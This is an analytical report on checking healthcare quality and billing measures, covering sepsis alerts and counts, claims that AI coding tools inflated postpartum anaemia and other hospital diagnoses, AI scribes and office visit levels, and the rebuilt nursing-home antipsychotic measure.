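Of the four tests of independence, the Adult Sepsis Event does worst on whether a tool can change the behaviour that produces the signal. Clinicians decide when to take cultures, measure lactate and give antibiotics, and many hospitals use software that prompts them to do so.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of 60,055 patients, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. According to the summary *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, the alert used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so it was not machine learning. The software first ran silently and later showed its alerts to staff. Visible alerts made staff 30% more likely to measure lactate within 12 hours and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

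More lactate testing raises the number of patients who meet the clinical criteria for sepsis. Suppose 1,000 patients with treated infections have raised lactate but meet no other criterion for organ dysfunction. If doctors test half of them, 500 count as having sepsis. If an alert increases testing by 30%, 650 do, even though the patients are no sicker. The clinical count would rise along with the coded count, and an auditor could take the agreement as proof that sepsis had become more common.

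Alerts can also lower the count. In the trial, they reduced the use of vasopressors, perhaps because earlier treatment prevented some patients from deteriorating. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% after adjustment. The problem of milder cases is unlikely to affect this result much, because the researchers counted deaths among all the ward patients, not only those labelled with sepsis.

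Studies of AI alerts are often weaker on this point. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, describes COMPOSER, a deep-learning tool used in two San Diego emergency departments. Researchers studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, some treated before the tool was introduced and some after. They found a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths and a 10% relative rise in adherence to the sepsis bundle, a set of recommended steps that includes cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics. The tool may well have saved lives, but because the study included only patients with sepsis, extra testing could have lowered the death rate by adding milder cases. Most of the evidence has a similar weakness. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of 22 studies, included only one randomised trial.

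Blood cultures alone would be a poor signal. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that 80.3% of 659 children with an alert on admission had a blood culture, but doctors formally managed only 8.2% as sepsis cases. The study does not show how many would have had cultures without the alert. For adults, the four-day antibiotic rule should limit this problem.

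Including lactate in the clinical criteria can make sepsis appear to rise because more patients are being tested. In the Boston chart review, the share of patients with severe sepsis who had a lactate test rose from 30% in 2003 to 77% in 2012. Clinically defined sepsis rose by 18.6% over the decade with lactate included and by 7.7% without it. In the national study, the trend was flat without lactate but rose by 3.5% a year with it. Rhee and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude lactate from their main trend analysis for this reason.

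An auditor tracking sepsis coding after a hospital installs an AI tool should do the same and report how many patients had cultures and lactate tests in each period. Rhee and colleagues also tried a shorter list of organ criteria: vasopressors, at least two days of ventilation, or a rise in creatinine. By that definition, the sepsis rate at the Boston hospitals barely changed, from 597 to 574 cases per 10,000 admissions. Few doctors would start a vasopressor or a ventilator because of a reminder alone, and hospitals measure creatinine routinely.

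These changes do not help if the coding tool itself uses the criteria, as the hypothetical anaemia tool used haemoglobin results. If it coded sepsis in every patient who met the full Adult Sepsis Event criteria, about 30% of its codes would be wrong by the Sepsis-3 standard.

### Sepsis measures in American hospitals

CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* divides the number of sepsis patients who died or went to hospice by the number expected given how ill the patients were. It finds these patients from clinical data instead of diagnosis codes, so a hospital cannot lower its ratio simply by giving the sepsis code to milder cases.

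A hospital could still lower the ratio by coding more of its patients' other diseases, because CDC takes those from claims when it calculates expected deaths. If 90 patients die and the model expects 100 deaths, the ratio is 0.90. If more thorough coding raises the expected number to 110, the ratio falls to 0.82 with the same 90 deaths. The measure is not yet in general use. CDC's *Sepsis Awareness Month Partner Call* (2026) said in August that the agency was still testing the data pipeline and that early adopters would follow.

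Medicare has meanwhile chosen a measure that depends on codes. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from the agency that runs Medicare, announced in July that it would add readmissions after sepsis to a programme that cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), written for hospital finance managers, says the measure covers patients aged 65 and over with sepsis as the principal diagnosis. It estimates that the change will save Medicare about $170 million and cost the average penalised hospital another $63,500.

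Some commenters asked CMS to wait until there was national agreement on how to define sepsis. CMS replied that complete uniformity was unnecessary and that the measure had undergone rigorous testing. But a hospital that codes milder cases is likely to have fewer readmissions per sepsis patient, just as it has fewer deaths. The measure adjusts for age, other diseases and markers of severe sepsis, but CMS calculates it from claims and similar billing data, so a coding tool can also influence the adjustment.

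The first payment cuts will come in fiscal year 2030, based on hospital stays between July 2026 and June 2028. Hospitals that install coding tools during those two years will change the data used to calculate the penalties, and checking the effect will require clinical data from before installation.

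## Coded severity against the treatment given

Insurance claims list treatments as well as diagnoses, so insurers can check whether hospitals that report sicker patients also treat them more, even though most insurers can't see the laboratory results and drug records that researchers use to count sepsis. The best-known such check is the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's March 2026 study of anaemia after childbirth, by analysts at its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. The association's members pay these hospital bills, so they have a financial interest in finding that the extra diagnoses are unjustified.

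### Anaemia and transfusions

The analysts used claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers with about 62 million members. They first looked at DRGs that have more than one severity version and called a stay complex if it was assigned to a version with complications. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals where complexity grew most, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

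Maternity stays stood out, especially for their use of D62, the diagnosis code for anaemia caused by recent blood loss. The analysts compared use of this code with transfusions, which they identified from procedure codes and billing lines for blood. They then divided hospitals with more than 250 maternity stays into two groups, according to whether the share of stays with the code had grown by at least 30%.

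| Share of maternity stays | Anaemia code, April–June 2022 | Anaemia code, January–March 2025 | Transfusion, April–June 2022 | Transfusion, January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Code grew by 30% or more | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These percentages imply that the high-growth hospitals handled a little over a quarter of the maternity stays and accounted for about nine-tenths of the overall rise in the code. The analysts concluded that coding had changed more than patients had, and estimated the extra spending on maternity stays at $22 million.

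They grouped the hospitals by growth in the code, so part of this result, the rise in the first group, was guaranteed. Hospitals that start low also reach the 30% growth threshold more easily. A hospital at 4.0% needs 1.2 more diagnoses per 100 stays, while one at 7.9% needs 2.4 more. Small hospitals could cross the threshold by chance. If the minimum of 250 stays covers all three years, the smallest hospitals had about 21 maternity stays a quarter and one or two coded patients.

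But sorting hospitals by the code doesn't determine how their transfusions change, so the gap between coding and transfusions is still informative. Across all hospitals, without any sorting, the gap is smaller but in the same direction.

The high-growth hospitals also started at 4.0%, about half the rate of the others. The first half of their rise, to about 8%, brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest took them well above. Under-recording is a plausible reason for the low start, because their transfusion rate in 2022 was only about a quarter below that of the other hospitals.

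### Were transfusions flat?

Transfusion rates at the high-growth hospitals rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, a 50% increase, or between 35% and 67% allowing for rounding. The association describes transfusion rates as flat, and they look flat on its chart because the chart is scaled to fit a code whose use tripled.

The high-growth hospitals recorded one extra transfusion for every 21 extra diagnoses, and their number of diagnoses per transfusion rose from 5 to about 10. The other hospitals ended the period with about 7.5. If the high-growth hospitals had coded anaemia at that ratio, their transfusion rate of 1.2% would have implied a code rate of about 8.9%. They reported 12.3%, which leaves 3.4 of the 8.3 extra percentage points unexplained, or between 2.5 and 4 after allowing for rounding. This is still a large discrepancy, but it is less than half the one the association describes. The calculation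 assumes that the other hospitals coded correctly.

It also assumes that the rise in transfusions was real. The study gives no patient counts or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether it was. If the high-growth hospitals had 1,500 maternity stays a quarter between them, 0.8% and 1.2% would be 12 and 18 patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 stays, the counts would be 400 and 600, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

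A chart on the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's web page about the same research gives different figures. Use of the code rises from 3% to 15% at high-growth hospitals and from 5% to 7% at the others, while transfusions rise from 0.7% to 0.9% at high-growth hospitals and from 0.6% to 1.1% at the others. In this version, transfusions increased more at the hospitals where coding increased less. The web page also gives $22 million as the cost of one year, while the full study gives it as the cost over the whole period. The association doesn't explain either difference.

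Sobel (2026), a doctor at Tennessee's Blue Cross plan, prepared slides for state legislators showing that coded anaemia rose from 4.6% to 7.1% of maternity stays between 2021 and 2025. The share of coded patients who received a transfusion fell from 8% to 6.5%. Per 1,000 maternity stays, that is 46 coded patients and 3.7 transfusions among them in 2021, and 71 coded patients and 4.6 transfusions in 2025. Transfusions among coded patients therefore rose by a quarter per 1,000 stays, although the slide summarised the change as "More diagnoses, fewer treatments". The share fell because diagnoses grew faster than transfusions, just as sepsis mortality falls when hospitals add milder cases.

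Sobel's other example was sepsis with major complications. He reported that diagnoses rose by 7% without a rise in treatment, and that the average stay fell by 1.1 days. Adding correctly diagnosed but milder cases would also shorten the average stay, so these figures don't show whether the new diagnoses were wrong. According to BCBST's *sharing insights on medical claims accuracy*, Sobel told the legislators that the plan did not consider the discrepancies fraudulent or believe that providers were miscoding on purpose.

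### One insurer's audit

Wholly reliable separation of mild anaemia from no anaemia isn't possible using transfusions, because neither calls for blood, so somebody has to read the charts. One Blue Cross insurer did so at a hospital system in its network that was among the largest national outliers in the March study. The share of maternity stays coded for anaemia there rose from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. The insurer's staff, working with its own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia.

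This is the strongest evidence in the study. Per 1,000 maternity stays, the system coded anaemia in 29 patients in 2022 and 235 in 2024. If the audited charts were typical of the 2024 cases, fewer than 47 of the 235 patients had anaemia by the insurer's criteria. If all 29 diagnoses in 2022 were right, the 2024 coding added at most 18 true cases and at least 188 unsupported ones.

The study doesn't report how many charts the insurer read, but a small sample alone would not overturn the finding. If 4 of 20 charts had met the criteria, the score interval would run from 8% to 42%, so most of the codes would still be unsupported. How the insurer chose the charts matters more. If it picked only patients who had no transfusion, for example, the true share of supported codes would be higher than in the sample.

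The study doesn't list the clinical criteria either, and the outcome could have depended on them. As with sepsis, whether a code is right can depend on the definition used. If the insurer required a litre of blood loss, a woman who lost 700 millilitres and became anaemic would not have met the criteria.

The insurer also did not report auditing an ordinary hospital by the same standard. Perhaps only half of the anaemia codes at a typical hospital would pass, which would make the outlier look less exceptional. Either way, the result comes from one of the most extreme systems in the country, so it is weak evidence about the other high-growth hospitals, where the code reached 12.3% on average.

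### Whether the hospitals used AI

Blue Health Intelligence grouped hospitals by their coding and inferred a role for AI from the timing, adoption surveys and vendors' press releases. It did not measure AI use at each hospital. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any.

The association's web page adds that the researchers reviewed hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly disclosed AI use, then found others nationwide with the same coding patterns. But it would be circular to identify likely AI users by their coding and then treat that coding as an effect of AI.

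The timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the rise than it first appears. The analysts treat 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, and 2024–2025 as the period when early adopters deployed the tools more fully. But at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, which is more than half of the total increase. The share grew by about 1.2 percentage points a quarter before that and 1.1 points a quarter afterwards. If generative AI had been the main cause, the rise should have sped up. Older coding software, documentation drives or staff training could each have produced a steady increase. The study also cites earlier research showing that hospitals shifted towards higher-severity billing from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019.

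At the other 90% of hospitals, part of the increase is probably seasonal. Their share of complex stays rose every winter and fell every spring, and the study compares a spring with a winter. From spring 2022 to spring 2024, their share rose by only 1.3 points. The season matters much less for the fast-growing hospitals, whose share rose by 8.3 points between the same two springs.

The study's appendix lists 19 health systems that appear in vendors' announcements. With the date each system switched its tool on, the analysts could have used a better design, difference-in-differences, to compare the change in coding at those systems with the change at hospitals that had not yet adopted a tool. Announcements are a poor guide to when a system adopted a tool, and sometimes to whether it did. Cedars-Sinai, for instance, is on the list because it invested in a coding company.

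The spending estimates have a similar gap because they attribute the full cost of the rise in complexity to coding, even if some patients really were sicker. The analysts calculated what hospital stays in the later period would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. For example, if a complex stay costs $20,000 and a simple one $14,000, an increase in the complex share from 50% to 55% adds $300 to the average stay, and the method assigns all of it to coding.

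Using this method, the association attributes about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding, "without a corresponding increase in care provided". But the study compares codes with care for only one diagnosis, anaemia. The association also estimates on its web page that $663 million of inpatient spending may be tied to AI coding tools. The $22 million for anaemia is about 3% of that.

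### The hospitals' replies

Hospitals' representatives have mostly objected to using transfusions as the test. HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, quotes its analyst Shawn Stack in *Payer study* (2026). He says doctors manage many cases of postpartum anaemia with iron, medication, monitoring or observation, and that "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis."

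The coding rules support him. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, the coding specialist Cheryl Ericson explains that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition led to clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. A mother can therefore have a valid anaemia code without treatment if nurses check her blood count more often because she bled heavily. An insurer that accepts the code only after a transfusion applies a stricter rule than the official one.

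Ericson is less convincing when she suggests that drugs that make the womb contract can indicate treatment of anaemia. Hospitals routinely give such a drug after birth to prevent bleeding, so nearly every mother would qualify as treated. Even when the drug is given to treat bleeding, the woman may not be anaemic. In practice Ericson is stricter, and would not ask a doctor to consider the diagnosis on the basis of routine daily blood counts. She also concedes that some consulting companies have pushed the boundaries and that some hospitals may over-report the diagnosis.

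More women may also be bleeding heavily, or staff may have become better at noticing it. Ericson cites reports of rising haemorrhage rates in rich countries and new hospital safety standards for haemorrhage. These could explain a gradual rise everywhere, but they fit less well with a rise almost entirely at hospitals with about a quarter of the maternity stays, unless those hospitals adopted the standards much later than the others.

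The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) relies on broader trends, chiefly an older and sicker population and the move of simple cases out of hospital. It adds that several insurers tell the government and investors that their own members are getting sicker, while disputing the same claim from hospitals. This is a fair objection to the spending estimate, which leaves no room for sicker patients. It does little to explain postpartum anaemia coding, because new mothers are not an ageing population in the usual sense and American births have not moved out of hospital in large numbers. Neither trend could explain an eightfold rise in one system's anaemia code in two years. Neither Ericson nor Stack addresses the audit of that system.

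A diagnosis can also satisfy the coding rules and still bring in money for care that nobody gave, a problem the replies don't resolve. Medicare classifies anaemia from blood loss as a complication, and according to RACmonitor that class is meant for conditions that would keep at least three-quarters of patients in hospital for at least one more day. If hospitals now report it for mothers who need only a blood test and some iron, each code may be correct while the average coded patient costs far less to treat than the payment is meant to cover. In that case an auditor would find no errors, and the right response would be to change the price.

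### Data that could decide the question

The rise in coded anaemia could reflect heavier bleeding, more complete recording or unsupported codes. Each predicts something different in the hospital's clinical records:

| Measurement | More heavy bleeding | More complete recording | Unsupported codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in haemoglobin, all mothers | Larger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Measured blood loss, all mothers | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
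| Capture rate among mothers with a large fall in haemoglobin | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Code-only share | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Iron treatment, all mothers | More | Unchanged, unless the diagnosis prompts it | Unchanged, unless the tool prompts it |
| Transfusions, all mothers | More | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Transfusion data can't distinguish between the last two explanations, which are the ones insurers and hospitals disagree about. An auditor can tell them apart with the capture rate and the code-only share, but calculating either one requires haemoglobin results.

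The auditor should compare haemoglobin on admission with a result from a fixed time after the birth, such as the next morning. A single low value is poor evidence of blood loss because pregnancy dilutes the blood and many women arrive in labour already anaemic. A large fall is better evidence, although intravenous fluids also lower the result temporarily. If a coding tool used the same results, its codes will agree with them by design, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the laboratory.

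Measured blood loss can provide an independent check on coded severity. Ericson cites the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which defines maternal haemorrhage as a loss of at least a litre, or any loss with signs of low blood volume, within 24 hours of birth. Some delivery wards weigh pads and measure collected fluid, while others estimate by eye. Visual estimates tend to be too low when bleeding is heavy, so a ward that starts to weigh will report more haemorrhages even if its patients bleed no more than before. The auditor should compare only periods in which the ward used the same method.

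Intravenous iron is reasonable evidence that a doctor took the anaemia seriously. Iron tablets are weaker evidence because they are cheap, many pregnant women already take them, and women can buy them without a prescription, which is also why insurance claims miss much of the iron that mothers take.

The insurers' claims data include admission and discharge dates, so the analysts could also have compared how long mothers with and without the anaemia code stayed in hospital, separately for vaginal births and caesareans. If the extra coded mothers at high-growth hospitals went home as soon as similar mothers without the code, the insurers paid more for them without funding any extra days of care. That would support the insurers' case about cost, but it would not show that any diagnosis was false.

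### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026, the association published a larger estimate covering more diagnoses. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that more intense hospital care added $942 million to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than five dollars per person per year.

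In the new analysis, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage among patients who had major bowel surgery rose by 55% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, but the association says transfusions did not.

Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's argument that such secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to detect. That describes excess acid and anaemia well, but not partial blockages, which doctors diagnose from symptoms and scans. Yet blockages had the larger of the two reported increases. They are also difficult to check against treatment, because the bowel operation may itself be the treatment. Niasse gives no starting rates, so the 55% increase could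 be from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%.

The association's staff are more careful about AI in interviews than in the press release. Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, says in the release that AI is finding more billable conditions, "not sicker patients". He later told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that the findings suggest AI is "playing a role". Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who allows that "there may be an element of correct coding" but thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely. Her main reason is that similar hospitals with similar patients have diverged. This is a good reason to suspect coding, but a hospital that codes more thoroughly may also be coding more accurately.

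The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. It repeated that patients are older and more complex, and accused insurers of using automated payment cuts of their own. Bot Mutiny points out that the release names no hospitals or vendors and does not establish that any particular diagnosis was improper. As in March, there appears to be no hospital-by-hospital measure of AI use. The association cites only the general figure that over 60% of hospital systems adopted AI coding tools during the period when complex coding grew.

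Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the extra diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had not recorded before, while others don't affect the patient's care but still raise the payment. On this interpretation, which is probably the most reasonable one, AI makes it easier to collect money that the payment rules already offered.

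### Why visit levels are harder to check

Office visits rarely have an equivalent of the transfusion, because a decision can be complex enough to justify a high visit level without leading to any treatment. Suppose a patient with a worn hip and a weak heart discusses surgery with her doctor for half an hour, and they decide against it. The visit justifies a high level, but no later claim will show an operation, a new drug or a test. For another patient, renewing a long-standing prescription may help justify the same level. Comparing visit levels with treatment would therefore make the first patient's doctor look worse than the second's.

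In Trilliant Health's study of six health systems with AI scribes, the steepest change was in new-patient visits at one system, where the share billed at the top two levels rose from 60.5% in 2018 to 80.0% in 2024. For established patients, Trilliant's national figures for doctors' offices provide a rough comparison. The share of visits billed at level four alone rose by 6.5 points in the five years to 2023, which is equivalent to 7.8 points over six years. Three of the six systems rose by between 7.4 and 8.0 points, so their increases look ordinary.

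Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024. Both years came after the billing rules changed, which helps separate the effect of the scribes from that of the new rules. The share of high-level visits by established patients rose in every group of diagnoses. It rose most, from 46.6% to 62.9%, in the group that includes check-ups, screening and follow-up, where patients often have no current illness to treat. For ear diseases it rose by only two percentage points. Longer notes might matter most at visits that cover many subjects, though doctors may also have taken a few years to make full use of the new rules. Trilliant favours more complete documentation as the explanation, but its data don't measure what doctors did during the visits.

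A study by Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, compared doctors who adopted a scribe with those who didn't. According to UCSF, the adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units and saw 2.8% more patients, which works out to about 2.9% more units per visit. Extra visits therefore explain roughly half of the gain, and the cause of the other half is unclear.

The university values the gain at $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare rates. A vendor cited in the March Blue Cross study advertises $13,000 per clinician, although private insurers' higher prices could explain some of that difference.

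UCSF takes the unchanged rate of denied claims as a sign that the scribes' notes met insurers' standards. That inference is reasonable, but the denial rate is weak evidence about care. Insurers judge a visit's billing level largely from the claim and, if they ask for it, the note. A scribe that writes fuller notes makes a high level easier to defend whether or not the visit was complex, so the denial rate is a poor independent signal.

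Time is easier to check for doctors who bill by it. A level-four visit with an established patient requires at least 30 minutes, so a doctor who billed 20 of them by time in one day would have spent at least ten hours on them. An auditor could compare that total with appointment schedules and the electronic record's log of when the doctor opened and closed each chart. But the claim doesn't show whether the doctor chose the level by time or by complexity, and a doctor who used complexity may correctly bill level four after 15 minutes.

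For those visits, reviewers would have to grade a sample of them from the recordings, without seeing the scribe's note or the billed level. Trilliant Health's example of the price difference between neighbouring levels is $10 to $40, which is probably less than an expert review of one visit would cost. An insurer could afford to review only a sample, and would learn more about a health system's general practice than about any one bill.

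A health system could learn more by introducing scribes to its doctors in random order and comparing visit levels with the number of tests, referrals, new prescriptions and return visits per patient. If levels rose while the others stayed the same, the scribes probably changed the record more than the care. The system would still need the blinded review to learn whether the old levels were too low or the new ones too high.

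## Documented care against dispensing, hospital claims and device records

Nursing homes report to Medicare on the care they give and on what happens to their residents. Pharmacies and hospitals bill separately for some of the same events, such as supplying a drug or treating a broken hip, so an auditor can compare a home's reports with those bills. Auditors can seldom check the complexity of an office visit this way. Nearly all the evidence concerns forms that staff filled in before current AI tools, but software that drafts or prompts those entries would affect the same figures.

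### Antipsychotic drugs and missing claims

Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and a few other psychiatric conditions. Nursing homes also give them to residents with dementia, often to keep them calm, although the drugs increase these residents' risk of death. Medicare publishes each home's antipsychotic rate for long-stay residents, those who have stayed more than 100 days, and a low rate helps the home's star rating.

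Until January 2026, this figure came entirely from the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment that staff complete for every resident at least once every three months. Staff record whether the resident received an antipsychotic in the previous seven days. Residents with a reported diagnosis of schizophrenia were excluded, so a home could lower its rate by giving antipsychotics to fewer residents, by failing to report their use or by reporting more schizophrenia.

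*CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* (2021), a report from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared nursing homes' 2018 resident assessments with insurance claims for residents aged 65 and over. Pharmacy claims showed antipsychotic prescriptions for 249,135 long-stay residents. For 12,091 of them (5%), the home had not reported any antipsychotic in the same quarter. The two sources agree fairly closely, and some of the gap is legitimate. A resident who took the drug for three weeks between two assessments would have a pharmacy claim and two correct assessments that show no drug.

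Diagnoses matched claims less well. Homes reported schizophrenia in 98,227 residents, and 29,617 of them (30%) had no claim for it in two years of visits, procedures and tests. Of that group, 71% had a pharmacy claim for an antipsychotic, so the diagnosis was keeping them out of the published antipsychotic rate. HHS OIG acknowledged that some may have had schizophrenia, but they had then apparently gone two years without care for a serious illness. The mismatches were concentrated in certain homes, and in 52 of them they involved at least a fifth of all residents. Skilled Nursing News' *Remaining ‘High and Unchanged’ For A Decade, OIG Report Slams Nursing Home* (2022) describes a five-star home that reported 36 residents with schizophrenia in 2019, of whom three had a matching claim.

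### From 30% to 8%

Acumen, a contractor Medicare hired to help redesign the measure, repeated the comparison using 2021 data. Its *Technical Expert Panel (TEP) for Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic* (2023) reports nearly the same result for drugs, with 4.6% of long-stay users missing from the assessments. But only 8.3% of long-stay residents with reported schizophrenia lacked a matching claim.

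Most of the difference came from the list of diagnosis codes. Acumen accepted claims for several related disorders that the inspector general had not counted, chiefly schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with those of a mood disorder. When Acumen used the inspector general's shorter list, it found a gap similar to the original 30%.

The longer list fits the assessment form better, because the form gives schizoaffective disorder as an example of what to record under schizophrenia. Many of the 29,617 residents were therefore probably counted as mismatches only because of the codes chosen. But Acumen's list may be too broad. Members of its expert panel objected that it included delusional disorder and other conditions distinct from schizophrenia. A claim for schizoaffective disorder is also weak evidence if the doctor made the diagnosis to justify the drug.

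Among residents aged 85 and over, 17.1% of reported schizophrenia still had no matching claim, compared with 5.5% among those under 65. This is suspicious because schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, so one would expect false diagnoses to be more common among the oldest residents. However, residents whose illness has been stable for decades may also see doctors about it less often.

Acumen then looked for homes that reported unusually high rates of schizophrenia and unusually few matching claims, and found 44. On average, they reported schizophrenia in 38% of residents, compared with 11% nationally. Most had poor overall ratings, but only nine had fewer than four stars for the long-stay quality measures, which include the antipsychotic rate. One would expect this pattern if the diagnoses were improving the homes' ratings.

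Acumen identified 67 homes with both high antipsychotic use and many unreported users. Of these, 59% had three stars or fewer for quality measures, and four in five had one or two stars for staffing. Careless form-filling by overstretched staff would explain this as well as deceit would. The low quality ratings don't rule out deceit, because Acumen selected homes with very high drug use, which would report a poor rate even if they hid some users.

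### What inspectors found

Longer trends also raised suspicion. According to CMS, the published antipsychotic rate fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of all residents whose assessments recorded an antipsychotic fell only from just over 25% to about 21%, while reported schizophrenia rose from 6.5% to 11.4%. These figures cover different years and groups of residents, so they cannot be subtracted from each other. But the published rate would fall faster than actual use if homes were moving residents who took the drugs into the excluded group.

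Acumen's panel offered innocent explanations for the rise in schizophrenia: people with the illness are living longer, psychiatric units have closed, and some nursing homes now specialise in mental illness. A Medicare official replied that inspections since 2015 had found many homes with inappropriate schizophrenia diagnoses, including some with no supporting documents.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes inspections of 40 homes that drew on records, direct observation and interviews with staff and families. At one home, the published antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added schizophrenia diagnoses. At another, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in a single day. Several homes "corrected" assessments they had already sent to Medicare. One medical director called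 schizoaffective disorder "a wastebasket diagnosis" that satisfied the pharmacy.

In some homes, alerts in the electronic record identified residents who took an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis, and prompted nurses to add one. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says the inspections took place between 2018 and 2021. Nothing in the report suggests that these alerts used AI, but a modern coding tool that looks for a diagnosis to explain each drug could produce the same false records, even if nobody meant to deceive.

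The inspector general chose the 40 inspections deliberately, so they don't show how common the practice was. But they provide evidence about why particular diagnoses were in the records, which the claims comparison did not.

### The rebuilt measure

In January 2026, Medicare began publishing a version of the antipsychotic rate that combines assessments with claims. A resident now counts as a user if the assessment reports the drug or if a pharmacy filled a prescription for it during the quarter while the person lived in the home. Claims must now also support a schizophrenia diagnosis, and the period Medicare searches for them depends on the resident's age and admission date, according to Provider Magazine. The new version also excludes hospice patients and people without continuous insurance records.

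Before the change, CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) projected that the national rate would rise from 14.64% to 16.98%. The rate can rise this way without anyone receiving more drugs. Suppose homes report schizophrenia in 110 of 1,000 long-stay residents and antipsychotic use in 130 of the other 890, a rate of 14.6%. Pharmacy claims show another 13 users among the 890, which raises the rate to 16.1%. Claims also don't support 12 of the 110 schizophrenia diagnoses, so those 12 people are added to the 890. Nine of them take antipsychotics, which brings the rate to 152 out of 902, or 16.9%.

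In Acumen's earlier tests, the average home's rate was 14.5% under the old method, 15.2% after adding pharmacy claims and 15.8% after also checking diagnoses. The two steps therefore seem to have mattered about equally, although each test covered fewer residents than the one before. Checking diagnoses against traditional Medicare claims alone would have excluded about half of all stays from the measure. The final version excludes fewer by also using records from Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

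Medicare awards points for this measure by dividing homes into ten equal groups, so the national rise can lower a home's star rating only if the home does worse relative to the others. In Acumen's tests, adding pharmacy claims hardly changed the order of homes, with a correlation of about 0.96 between old and new rates. When Acumen also checked diagnoses, the correlation fell to between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the method. Some of that fall may reflect the smaller group of residents, but it suggests that the old measure ranked homes partly by how they recorded schizophrenia.

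### Errors in the new version

The rebuilt measure also produces false alarms. Provider Magazine gives the example of a resident with dementia whose home manages her behaviour without drugs. She goes to hospital in an emergency, and staff there give her an antipsychotic and include it in the orders for her return. If the pharmacy fills that order before the home can cancel it, she still counts as a user for the quarter.

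*CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*, a notice from the nursing-home trade association WHCA, reported that Medicare had also made a mistake by counting some residents with a history of schizophrenia whom its rules excluded. Medicare planned to correct the affected homes' rates, and the thresholds for star ratings, on 29 April 2026. Until then, an auditor who compared old and new rates could have blamed a home for Medicare's error.

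The drug list can also cause errors. In March 2026, CMS reported in a correction to its *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Quality Measures User's Manual* (2026) that the drug-code lists first published with the new measure were out of date. CMS had used the right lists in its own calculations, but a home trying to reproduce its rate from the published lists might have got a different result. Acumen's draft list had included carbamazepine, which treats epilepsy, and prochlorperazine, which doctors often prescribe for nausea. Panel members asked for both to be removed.

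Another panel member argued that pressure to reduce antipsychotics had led some homes to use anticonvulsants instead, which the member considered at least as harmful. If so, the published rate and the pharmacy claims for antipsychotics would both fall while residents remained sedated. An auditor would notice this only by checking claims for other sedating drugs.

### Four medication events

Much of the disagreement between records of antipsychotic use arises because they cover different events. A doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacy dispenses it, a nurse administers it and the patient takes it. Any of these can happen without the next, so an auditor should first decide which event the metric is supposed to count.

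| Event | Usual record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed | Doctor's order | The patient may never collect the drug |
| Dispensed | Pharmacy claim | The drug may stay in a cupboard; drugs bought with cash or covered by a hospital's package payment have no claim |
| Administered | Nurse's medication record | The nurse may record a dose she did not give, or the patient may spit it out |
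| Taken | Blood or urine test, or watched swallowing | A test covers only a short period and may not show the dose |

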